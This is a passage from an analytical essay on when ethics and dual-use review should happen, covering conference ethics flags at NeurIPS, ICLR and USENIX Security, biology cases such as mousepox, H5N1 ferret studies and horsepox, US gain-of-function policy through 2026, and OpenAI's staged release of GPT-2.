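The 2021 figures also give some idea of how many problems reviewers miss. As part of a wider experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which did not see each other's reviews. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

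This allows a rough estimate of *b*, the share of harmful projects that late review catches, which the model above set at 80%. Suppose about half the flags were mistaken and the two committees never mistakenly flagged the same paper. Each committee then found 11 or 12 papers with real problems, and the other committee caught three of those, or about a quarter. The true share is probably lower, since a problem that one committee spots is likely to be obvious. If a fifth of the harm comes before submission, late review with *b* at 25% and the other numbers unchanged would avert about 10% of all harm instead of 32%.

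Three papers are a very small sample, and a paper with an ethical problem does not necessarily come from a harmful project. Conferences also have other ways to find such papers. In both years the NeurIPS organisers searched the submissions for words such as "surveillance" and found papers that no reviewer had flagged. Even so, the three papers suggest that 80% was far too high for reviewers who flag papers without much guidance.

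Ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other on about 26% of the 2021 papers that two of them read. Both saw a problem in about 39%, and neither did in about 35%. NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 26% of all submissions. The flags may have hurt these papers' chances, but reviewers may also have flagged weak papers more often, since some ordinary reviewers flagged papers simply because they disliked them.

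### What authors change after a flag

The most direct evidence on whether late review changes research comes from a September 2026 study of ICLR by Nishi and colleagues. They chose ICLR because it makes all submissions and reviews public, including those of rejected papers. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged. Of these, 1,857 had been withdrawn or rejected.

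Nishi and colleagues then looked for later versions of the 1,857 papers. Authors often change titles and co-authors, so the team searched a large index of publications by title, surname and distinctive terms from the abstract. They narrowed 6,618 candidates to 601, then read each pair of papers to check that they described the same project, which left 446 resubmissions. For each, the four researchers found the original concern in the review and compared the relevant parts of the old and new papers.

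| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as claims or limitations | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, data access or release | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or tests | 5 | 1% |

In 76 papers (17%), the authors had therefore changed part of the research itself. Some had removed identifying details, obtained consent or an ethics board's review, or added safety tests.

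To learn why, the team read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length, and sometimes made concessions that they left out of the next version. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so an author who wanted a better average score had more to gain by answering the technical objections.

The team also asked those 25 papers' authors for interviews, and three agreed. One said that peer review was mostly a filter and that the resubmissions were mostly similar to the original, with extra tables and metrics. Another thought several criticisms were fair but that the central one was about presentation. That author's team cut the disputed material and recruited 5,000 people for another round of labelling. Three interviews cannot represent all 446 papers, and authors who agree to discuss an ethics flag may not be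 typical.

#### Reasons the true figure could be higher

The 17% excludes abandoned projects. Nishi and colleagues traced only about a quarter of the rejected and withdrawn papers, and nobody knows what happened to the other 1,411. Some authors may have abandoned their projects because of the flag, which would be the largest effect a flag could have. If 100 did, the share who responded would rise to about 32%.

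The study also leaves out the 641 flagged ICLR papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Their authors were still dealing with the conference when they prepared the final version, so they had more reason to keep their promises. The same was true of the eight conditional acceptances at NeurIPS, whose authors did what the conference required.

Many flags are mistaken, and authors are then right to change nothing. If a third of the 446 flags were unfounded, as the disagreements at NeurIPS suggest they might be, and none of those led to changes, the share would rise to about 26%. Rewording can also be a legitimate response. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021 often asked authors only to discuss a problem more fully, and an ICLR author who did that would be counted among the 153.

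#### Reasons the flag's effect could be smaller

Nishi and colleagues did not trace unflagged papers, so they have no baseline. Researchers often add tests and tidy up their data before resubmitting a rejected paper. If 10% of comparable unflagged papers gained similar safeguards, flags would account for about seven of the 17 percentage points. If 17% did, flags might have had no effect.

A change that precisely addresses the reviewer's concern may still have another cause, such as a new co-author or a different conference's rules. In six of the 25 cases the team read closely, the practice in question had existed before the flag. If researchers had consent all along but mention it only in the second version, their paper has improved but their participants are no better protected.

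These objections have opposite effects, and the data do not show which effect is larger. Still, half the authors had done nothing visible about a recorded concern, and mistaken flags would have to be very common to explain all of those cases. The result also fits Collingridge's dilemma, because most of the research was probably finished before anyone flagged it.

### The mandate in computer security

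Flags depend on a reviewer noticing a problem. For its 2025 meeting, USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences, tried to make authors look for problems themselves. It required an ethics section in every submission, gave authors an extra page for it, and warned that it might reject papers that failed to address possible harm.

*Ethics in Computer Security Research* reports that 839 of the 1,154 papers at the four conferences in 2024 did not discuss ethics at all. Most of these were technical papers, for example on theory or system design. Of the 116 papers involving human subjects, 102 did discuss ethics. But researchers, like the Minnesota team, do not always recognise that their work affects people. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said that the papers with the most ethical problems are those whose authors do not realise that ethics applies to them.

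In the first submission round, the conference rejected more than 20% of papers, mainly because their authors had missed the new rule requiring an ethics section. NeurIPS had rejected one paper in 9,122 for what its authors had done. A missing section is easy to detect and hard to dispute, so a conference can enforce the rule consistently. But the rule affects careless authors of harmless papers as much as anyone else, and a harmful study passes if its ethics section is well written.

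More than half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed thought writing an ethics section helped them reflect. One had thought about ethics more for USENIX Security than for any other conference, and now uses that reflection as a starting point for new papers. Two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared this to the way strict password rules lead people to reuse weak passwords.

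These interviews cannot show how common either response is. The 20 interviewees were published authors and conference organisers, and those who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part. The two confessions are still worth taking seriously, because people have little reason to invent them. Some of the copying may reflect poor guidance. One researcher who works on mathematical proofs could not find a category that fitted, and turned to related papers and language models for help.

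The mandate could hardly have changed the research behind the first round of papers, because much of it was probably finished before authors read the rule. Nobody seems to have measured the mandate's effect on projects that began later.

### Ways round a late decision

A paper rejected by one conference can still be accepted by another. One of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed had seen this happen to a paper rejected on ethical grounds, with both conferences among the four leading ones in security. Two others dismissed the worry that rejected authors publish elsewhere, because they thought papers in lesser venues have hardly any impact. That reasoning doesn't apply when the second venue is just as prestigious.

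When a rejected paper is resubmitted, the next committee may not know that it was flagged before. NeurIPS lets authors decide whether to make a rejected paper and its reviews public. It also tells reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, because these could reveal who wrote it. If the rough estimate from the 2021 experiment holds for other conferences, the next committee has about a three in four chance of not flagging a paper with a real problem. Nishi and colleagues therefore want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially.

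Authors can also publish before anyone has reviewed the work. NeurIPS allows preprints, and again tells reviewers not to search for them. This is a sensible way to keep reviewing fair, but it means an ethics reviewer might consider whether the depression team should restrict access to its model without knowing that the team put the model online in May. The programme chairs could check instead, since the conference has the authors' names. If a conference later attaches an ethical note to a paper, the copy on the preprint server usually lacks it.

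Hecht and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They wanted journalists who cover preprints to ask about harms as a reviewer would, and some would have preferred no coverage of preprints at all. Either approach might reduce the publicity a team gets from bypassing reviewers, but it would not affect anyone who downloads the model.

For most papers, posting a preprint before review does no harm, and it lets other scientists use the results months earlier. It becomes a problem when releasing the paper is itself dangerous. If a submission describes a security flaw, for example, the conference can require the authors to tell the manufacturer before publishing, but only if they have not already posted the paper.

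### Why conferences should still review

Review at submission covers researchers whom no ethics board or funder reviews. About 39% of the NeurIPS papers that Ashurst and colleagues studied had at least one author from industry, and 122 papers had only industry authors. Stanford's panel and the European Commission would have seen few of these projects as proposals. Conferences also receive work from countries where researchers have no access to an ethics board, so NeurIPS decided in 2022 not to require a board's approval.

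Review at submission cannot catch research that a company keeps to itself. But many companies and their scientists want to publish, so a conference can impose conditions on people over whom it has no other authority.

A conference can also reject a paper on ethical grounds. Most of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed considered this power essential but wanted it used only as a last resort. One former chair argued that if no paper is ever rejected for unethical behaviour, people inclined to behave unethically have no incentive to stop. Rare rejections may be enough if authors believe their own paper could be rejected, but this is difficult to check, because a conference would have no ethics rejections whether it had deterred every unethical paper or never looked for them.

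The other main argument for late review is that it teaches authors. For this reason, NeurIPS assigned ethics reviewers in 2021 even to flagged papers that were likely to be rejected on technical grounds. Checking only the likely acceptances would have saved a good deal of work, but the other authors would have learned nothing. However, authors replied to only 31% of the ethics reviews.

Review at submission seems to have helped create some of the earlier review that its critics prefer. Luccioni and colleagues write that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for their own internal reviews, some of which consider projects before they start. But Luccioni and colleagues organised that process and had an interest in its success, and the institutions may have had other reasons too.

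Researchers also drop some projects before a conference can review them. Several of the security researchers interviewed for *Ethics in Computer Security Research* had abandoned ideas because they could find no ethical way to carry them out. Conference statistics don't include these projects. But the researchers learned their standards from supervisors and colleagues as well as from reviewers, so the interviews cannot show how much conference review influenced these decisions.

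A randomised trial could test whether ethics review at submission changes what authors do later. NeurIPS already runs randomised trials of its reviewing process, with an ethics board's approval. A conference could take flagged papers whose problems seem minor, send a random half to ethics reviewers, and compare what both groups of authors do in their next two or three projects. All the serious cases would still go to ethics reviewers, so the trial would add little risk for anyone.

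## Dual-use biology: review of proposals and review of manuscripts

Biologists have been reviewing both proposals and finished manuscripts for possible misuse for more than twenty years, while conference committees are new to this kind of judgement. The possible harm in biology is also greater, since one engineered virus could harm more people than all the papers submitted to a conference in a year. Three episodes shaped most of how biologists conduct these reviews now.

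### Mousepox

Around 2000, Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra were looking for a way to control Australia's mouse plagues. They worked with mousepox, a virus that infects mice but not people, and were surprised when one of their altered viruses killed even mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains the fear that somebody could alter smallpox in the same way and defeat the vaccine.

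A committee reading the proposal would have seen a pest-control project using a virus harmless to humans. It could hardly have refused the project over a result that the researchers themselves did not expect. Later in 2001, two immunologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued that the researchers could have predicted the result from earlier experiments. If they were right, a reviewer who knew those experiments might have asked about this possibility, but nobody had a reason to send a mouse contraception study to such a reviewer.

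The question came up only after the result existed. The Australian government decided that publishing was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. The paper appeared in 2001. That autumn somebody posted anthrax to American senators and journalists, infecting 22 people and killing five. *Dual-use decision making* dates policymakers' interest in dual-use biology to the paper and the anthrax attacks.

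### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects. By 2011 each group had a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people.

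Anyone reading these proposals for possible misuse could have seen the danger, because the experiments aimed to make a deadly virus spread. But no US rule required a security review before funding. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, had proposed a system for finding such projects, which the government had not adopted. The board therefore did not consider the work until late 2011, when the manuscripts were already with *Science* and *Nature*.

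In December 2011 the NSABB advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. It had never given such advice before and could not enforce it. In January flu researchers agreed to pause this line of work, and Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the pause lasted about a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full.

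The NSABB changed its mind in March 2012 after reviewing revised manuscripts, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The researchers had added explanations, including that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. The board also knew by then that the government had no practical way to send the missing details only to scientists who needed them. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, with the methods included. The review delayed publication by months and improved the explanations, but it kept nothing from a reader who wanted to copy the work.

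### Horsepox

David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, led a team that recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seems to have died out in nature. The American company Tonix paid for the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics thought the project would show others that they could remake smallpox itself, which officially survives in only two laboratories.

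American policy on dual-use research did not apply to the project because the funding was private, the laboratory was in Canada, and horsepox was not on the American list of dangerous agents. Evans described the result to a World Health Organization committee in 2016, and the press reported it in 2017. By then, two leading journals had reportedly rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* then sent the paper to its own committee on dual-use research, whose members agreed that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. The journal published it in January 2018.

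The journal's committee was therefore one of the few bodies that formally considered how this result could be misused, and it did so more than a year after scientists outside the team had learned that the synthesis worked. Rejecting the paper would have withheld the method but could not have hidden that somebody had succeeded, and that success was much of what worried the critics.

### How journals screen manuscripts

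In early 2003, soon after the anthrax letters, a group of editors met scientists and security experts in Washington and then issued a joint statement of their general approach in several leading journals. *Dual dual-use research of concern* sets out the principles. Papers must contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work. Editors should have a way of reviewing papers that raise security concerns, and should consider changing or rejecting a paper if its potential harm outweighs its benefit to society.

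The first principle makes the last one hard to apply, because the details that let one laboratory check a result would usually let another misuse it.

Screening normally begins when a peer reviewer or editor notices something worrying in a paper, or when the paper concerns an organism on an official list. The editor in chief then passes it to a small committee or outside experts, who may clear it, ask the authors to explain their safety measures, ask them to remove material, or advise rejection. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, editors have almost always published such papers in full. They have usually asked for more detail on safety and security, and often printed an editorial explaining why the research was useful.

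#### The numbers

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), whose *Journal of Virology* had published the mousepox paper, received about 14,000 manuscripts in 2002. It gave special scrutiny to about 300 that dealt with listed agents and sent two of those to its publications board. Jan van Aken and Iris Hunger, who surveyed journals' biosecurity policies in 2009, reported that Nature's publisher had received some 74,000 biology papers over a few years, picked out 28 for security review, and rejected none of them on security grounds.

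That is about one paper in 2,600. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers flagged about one in 35, though for a much wider range of concerns, such as privacy and bias.

*One Study, Two Paths* reports a survey by Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals, of which 155 replied. Only 7.7% of those, about 12 journals, had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use without having heard the term. Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. The true shares may be lower, because journals that didn't reply probably cared less about the subject.

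Refusals are just as rare in the famous cases. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the disputed papers on the 1918 flu virus, two strains of bird flu, and horsepox, and in every case the editors and their advisers decided to publish. They may have been right each time. But a review that never refuses a paper has an effect only through what authors add, what they choose to leave out, and which papers they decide not to write.

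### Why a finished paper is hard to hold back

By the time editors see a manuscript, other people usually know what is in it. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, three months before the NSABB gave its first advice. Reviewers, co-authors and colleagues had copies of the draft. If one journal refuses a paper, the authors can try another, as the horsepox team did, and the next journal will probably have no policy on dual-use research.

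American law and policy make it harder to restrict a manuscript once the research is done. Since 1985 the government has followed a Reagan administration directive, NSDD-189, under which the results of basic research are either open or classified. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that classification would not have worked for the bird flu papers, because the researchers had done the work in ordinary unclassified laboratories. The constitutional protection of free speech also makes it very difficult for officials to forbid publication of an unclassified paper. In 2005 the US health department asked the journal of the National Academy of Sciences not to print a paper on how terrorists might poison the milk supply. The Academy delayed the paper, met officials to hear their objections, and then published it.

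Export controls are the main exception, because governments can require a licence for sending sensitive technology abroad, including written instructions. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed one to send his revised manuscript to *Science*. He objected but applied, and received the licence in April 2012. His institute then challenged the requirement in court. The first court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court later set that ruling aside without deciding whether a scientific paper needs a licence.

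Publishing a shortened paper and giving the full version to approved readers is a compromise that requires someone to decide which scientists qualify, check them, and keep the document from leaking. No institution existed in 2012 to do this. Scientists in poorer countries where bird flu is common might also be the last to get the full version.

Authors can choose to withhold part of their results. In 2013 researchers in California reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, but left out its genetic sequence because nobody knew of an antitoxin that worked against it. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin was effective, and the sequence was published. The restriction succeeded because the researchers proposed it themselves and because it could end once an effective antitoxin was found, neither of which was true of the bird flu papers.

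### The American move towards earlier review

The first major American report on the problem was the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after its chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" and recommended that local biosafety committees review them before they began, and that journals continue to police themselves at publication. The report also led to the NSABB.

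For eight years, little of this became compulsory. In 2005, three large British funders added questions about misuse to their grant reviews, although *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that little has been explained publicly about how such assessments work.

The bird flu dispute led to the first binding American policy on dual-use research, which the government issued in March 2012 while the NSABB was reconsidering the two papers. It required funding agencies to search their grants for seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents. A companion policy in 2014 required universities to do the same. Andrew Hebbeler, a White House science official, said this was because scientists know their own research best and new concerns may arise after the government's review (Medical Xpress, 2014). Both policies let most of this work go ahead with safeguards.

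In 2014, American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and bird flu samples, and somebody found old vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, describe how the debate moved from biosecurity (deliberate misuse) to biosafety (accidents). The shift matters for timing because a journal might in principle stop a terrorist who needs the information in a paper. But a pathogen can escape from a laboratory before anybody has written a manuscript, and then only review in advance can help.

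In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments on flu and on two dangerous coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017 under a framework known as P3CO, which required agencies to identify proposed experiments that could reasonably be expected to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen and send them to a health department panel before funding them. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that critics complained officials conducted these reviews largely in secret and ignored projects without government money.

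The Biden administration combined these rules into one policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It covered more experiments than before, though University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes it as narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control, gave it an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he regretted how little the public would learn about risky projects.

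The people who would have had to apply the policy were less happy with it. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's aims but found the text long, repetitive and unclear about what it covered. One said that people in their position "literally don't know how to apply this". President Trump withdrew the policy in May 2025, just before it would have taken effect, and ordered a stricter replacement.

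### The policy of July 2026

The White House released the replacement on 28 July 2026. Its full name is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and its central change is a ban. The government will not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research anywhere. A study of a biological agent, such as a microbe or a toxin, counts as dangerous if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

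- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or better at spreading;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Unlike the old policies, which began with a list of organisms, this one begins with the possible outcomes of the research, so it would have covered the horsepox work. It does not cover purely computational work unless a foreign institution or person of concern takes part.

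#### Before the grant

Suppose the Canberra mousepox team were at an American university and applied for a grant under these rules. The lead researcher must decide whether the work is dangerous gain-of-function research, or might become so, and sign a statement. A university official certifies the application. If the researcher decides that the work might become so, the researcher and an institutional review entity (a university committee of at least five people with relevant expertise) write a first analysis of risks and benefits before applying.

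If the agency then wants to fund the project, the two write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the experiments from producing a banned outcome. A single independent body for the whole government reviews both documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The review can be shortened to 30 days for emergencies or national security. The body's members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, security and ethics. The agency decides on funding only after receiving the recommendation.

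The mousepox team would probably have signed a statement that none of this applied. The policy tells scientists to count outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood" and leave out those they would consider possible but highly unlikely. Funding agencies check the statements in proposals they may fund, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements each year. An auditor who had read what Müllbacher and Lobigs had read might have stopped the proposal, but most auditors would have let it through.

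Under the policy, federal money could no longer fund the bird flu experiments, because they sought a listed outcome. The policy would still not cover the horsepox project, which took place in Canada. An American university that receives federal money for life sciences would have to identify such a project and report it to its main funding agency once a year, even if a company paid for it, but the policy does not forbid the company to pay. The policy's drafters acknowledge that stopping private work would need a new law.

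#### When the result is a surprise

The word "achieves" extends the policy to cases like mousepox. A project can be harmless when the agency funds it and later fall under the ban because of its results, so researchers must keep checking their work against the definition. If an unreviewed project starts to look potentially dangerous, they must halt it, analyse the risk with their university committee and tell the funder. If it may already meet the definition, they must stop at once and notify the committee, the university's contact person and the agency within 24 hours.

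The mousepox experiment would probably have qualified, so the team would have had to stop and report it. The altered virus defeated a vaccine, which is on the list. It could not infect people, but the policy counts an "information hazard", meaning harm from knowledge, among the possible consequences for society. Officials would have received the result within a day, far sooner than in 2001, and could have prevented more experiments of the same kind. But five or six scientists would already have known what killed the mice.

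A researcher who fails to recognise and report an unexpected danger can lose current funding and up to five years of eligibility, but reporting it means stopping the project. A scientist who suspects that a virus has acquired a dangerous property might therefore prefer not to run the test that would show it. The policy reduces this temptation by punishing a failure to recognise the danger as well as a failure to report it, but an agency would find it hard to prove that someone ought to have noticed.

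#### Publication

The policy has few provisions on manuscripts. If a journal asks authors to mention covered research in their cover letters, the authors must describe their precautions, any restrictions on information that came with the grant, and whether the university committee has reviewed the work. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for such papers, and editors "could consider" examining them more strictly. A project's plan may include warning a publisher before submission. Universities are also to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security.

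None of this gives an official the power to stop a paper. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's web page introducing the policy, says that the policy should not impede researchers' ability to publish. So the authors and an editor still decide what to do with an unexpected dangerous result, as they did with mousepox, although the funder now knows about it. If the journals that Resnik surveyed are typical, the editor will probably have no written policy.

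#### Waiting for guidance

Scientists still don't know how agencies will apply the definitions. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. The shorter period ended on 17 November 2026. A week later Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every project the agency had identified as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH has its own requirements.

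Universities have begun applying the policy with only its text to work from. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* says that potentially dangerous work needs review by the university's committee and by the "sponsor's own" independent body, although the policy creates one body for all sponsors. This is a small mistake, but an easy one to make without further guidance.

### The argument over the new policy

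The government argues that one standard is better than several overlapping and subjective ones, and that a body outside the funding agency will judge risks more impartially. The second argument is strong. Under the old rules, NIH decided which of the projects it wanted to fund were dangerous enough to send to another body for review, and an agency that has just chosen a proposal for its scientific merit is not well placed to make that decision. Dropping the list of organisms also closes a gap that the horsepox research had made obvious.

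A ban also suits harm that nobody can repair or compensate for. If a project has a small chance of starting a pandemic, reviewers who wrongly approve it may discover their mistake only after the harm is done. This reasoning also applies to the ban on funding "mirror" organisms, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. In 2024, dozens of scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror organisms, warned that such organisms might evade immune systems across much of the living world. Nobody had made one yet, so there was no manuscript to review. Scientists disagree about the ban, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy's reception.

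The main complaint is about the policy's wording. Lipsitch, who wanted stricter control, thinks officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The policy's list includes changing which hosts or tissues a virus infects, but virologists do this routinely, for example when they adapt a human virus to mice to test a drug. Whether such a study is banned, needs review or needs nothing depends on whether it "could" have significant consequences for society, and two competent scientists could easily disagree about that.

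The text is also inconsistent. One table allows potentially dangerous research after review, but the definition of a risk mitigation plan excludes any plan for carrying it out. Perhaps the drafters meant that researchers must change the experiments until they are no longer dangerous, but the guidance will have to settle this.

The pause that began in 2025 shows the harm to research more clearly than the policy's text does. Huxiu reports that it stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also affected some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the new policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. ASM argues that the banned categories are so broad that the ban will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds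 shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM's strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer laboratories and better training.

Critics who consider the pause too broad have the better evidence so far, because they can point to 40 actual projects, including tuberculosis studies that seem unlikely to cause the next pandemic. Defenders can answer that a temporary pause is a crude tool, and that the independent body exists to separate the tuberculosis studies from the dangerous ones. That answer is fair only if the body starts work soon, because a laboratory that cannot continue for a year and a half may lose staff and animals that a favourable decision will not bring back.

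A policy can define the research it covers by listing organisms or by describing outcomes. A list is easy to apply but misses whatever is not on it. A description of outcomes can catch the next case like horsepox, but it also leaves room for dispute over whether thousands of ordinary experiments are covered. The new policy describes outcomes and attaches heavy penalties to wrong judgments, so cautious universities will probably send far too much for review or advise their scientists to work on something else.

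### How many risky projects each stage found

| Review | What reviewers examined | What they singled out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals, 2002 | About 14,000 manuscripts | About 300, then 2 | The 2 went to the publications board |
| Nature's publisher, 2000s | About 74,000 biology papers | 28 | No refusals on security grounds |
| US agencies, by 2014 | A few hundred funded projects on 15 agents | A handful | Special attention |
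| US health department panel, from 2017 | Proposals that NIH referred | 3 by the early 2020s | Kawaoka's and Fouchier's new flu projects went ahead |
| Pause after the 2025 order | NIH-funded projects | 40 | Still on hold in November 2026 |

The rows are hard to compare because the agencies looked only at projects on the most dangerous organisms, while the journals looked at everything. If "a handful" means about five in 300, the agencies singled out between 1% and 2% of projects, while ASM singled out under 1% of the 300 manuscripts it examined closely. Given how few cases there are, these rates are similar.

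In the last two rows, the count for NIH rises from three projects to 40 within a few years, largely because officials were applying a broader definition under a president who wanted stricter rules. Either most of the 40 were false alarms or the panel missed nearly everything, depending on which criteria are right. Given the tuberculosis studies, the truth is probably closer to the first, but we can't tell from the counts alone.

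The small numbers before 2025 could mean that dangerous projects are very rare, or that reviewers were bad at recognising them. Proposal review stopped none of the three experiments. Reviewers could not easily have foreseen the mousepox result, the bird flu experiments were reviewed and funded, and no American reviewer had authority over the horsepox work. Journals at least formally discussed the last two. But these episodes are famous because they reached publication and caused a row. If a reviewer or a supervisor quietly talked somebody out of a similar experiment, nobody would have written about it.

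Biologists have no equivalent of the NeurIPS experiment that sent the same papers to two committees, but the new audits could provide one. Suppose universities file 2,000 negative statements in a year, the independent body checks a random 500, and five turn out to be wrong. That would suggest about 20 of the 2,000 were wrong, giving the first estimate of how many risky projects get past the proposal stage. However, the policy only requires the body to publish its recommendations, so it could keep the audit results private.

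## Dual-use AI research: review before release

Biology journals review manuscripts because dangerous results usually leave the laboratory in a manuscript. An AI project often also produces computer code and a trained model. The model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training software has adjusted until the model does its task well. A team can release the paper, code and model at different times, or withhold any of them. The depression team, for example, could publish its paper in March and never release its model.

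The model usually deserves the closest review, because anyone who downloads it can use it the same afternoon and nobody can take the copy back. Someone who reads the paper learns that the method works, but still has to find data, write software and pay for computing. A developer can instead keep the model on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, which lets it monitor how people use the model and cut off their access.

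Reviewers also have good reason to examine a model after training. Developers choose its size and data, but they do not program its abilities one by one, and they often learn what it can do only by testing it. Between training and release, they can measure the danger before anyone outside has the model.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text by predicting the next words. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, and held back the other three and the training data and code. It then released the larger versions one at a time to study the effects of each before deciding on the next.

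| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score (out of 10) | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | The paper |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Samples of the larger models' output |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | A legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | Software for detecting GPT-2's text |

The scores come from Cornell University, where researchers asked people how credible they found the models' text. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had helped choose the samples. Cornell was one of four outside institutions that studied the unreleased model. Another, the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on extremist material and showed that they could write propaganda for four ideologies, including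 white supremacy and anarchism.

Detection turned out to be hard. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered this too low to rely on alone. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 1,000 of a million posts were machine-written, it would catch 950 of those and wrongly flag about 50,000 human posts. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% accuracy or better, but even at 99.9%, half of the flagged posts in this example would be human.

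OpenAI released the full model in November because it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", only some discussion of spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its evidence came from the smaller versions, since the largest was not yet public, and spammers have no reason to report which software they use.

OpenAI's other reason for releasing the largest model was that it scored only slightly higher on credibility than the one before it. When a model is released in steps, each step may look small next to the last one even when the total is large, so a reviewer who makes only that comparison could approve every step. OpenAI had warned in August that a partner's findings or malicious use could change its plans, but it did not say how much of either would be enough.

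By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, and Nvidia trained a version more than five times as large. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers argued that these replications had made it pointless to withhold the model. Others had complained from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and that the secrecy mainly hurt academics who could not afford to train their own model. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include OpenAI, thought the staged release was "a useful experiment".

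The critics were probably right about GPT-2, but Eckersley's view is more convincing as a view about the method. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, also decided against releasing the large version, and the makers of a similar model, GROVER, held back their largest versions. So a developer could persuade others to wait, at least for a few months. That would be valuable if a model were dangerous and defenders could use the time well.

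### Earlier questions and a wider peer review

OpenAI and the non-profit Partnership on AI went on to work together on publication rules. After two years of workshops, the Partnership published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The third asked research leaders to discuss possible consequences with their teams at several points, starting when an idea is taking shape. These discussions could be regular conversations or a formal approval process, with more scrutiny for research that has high-stakes uses or greatly advances the field. If teams dealt with risks early, conferences would rarely need to withhold a paper.

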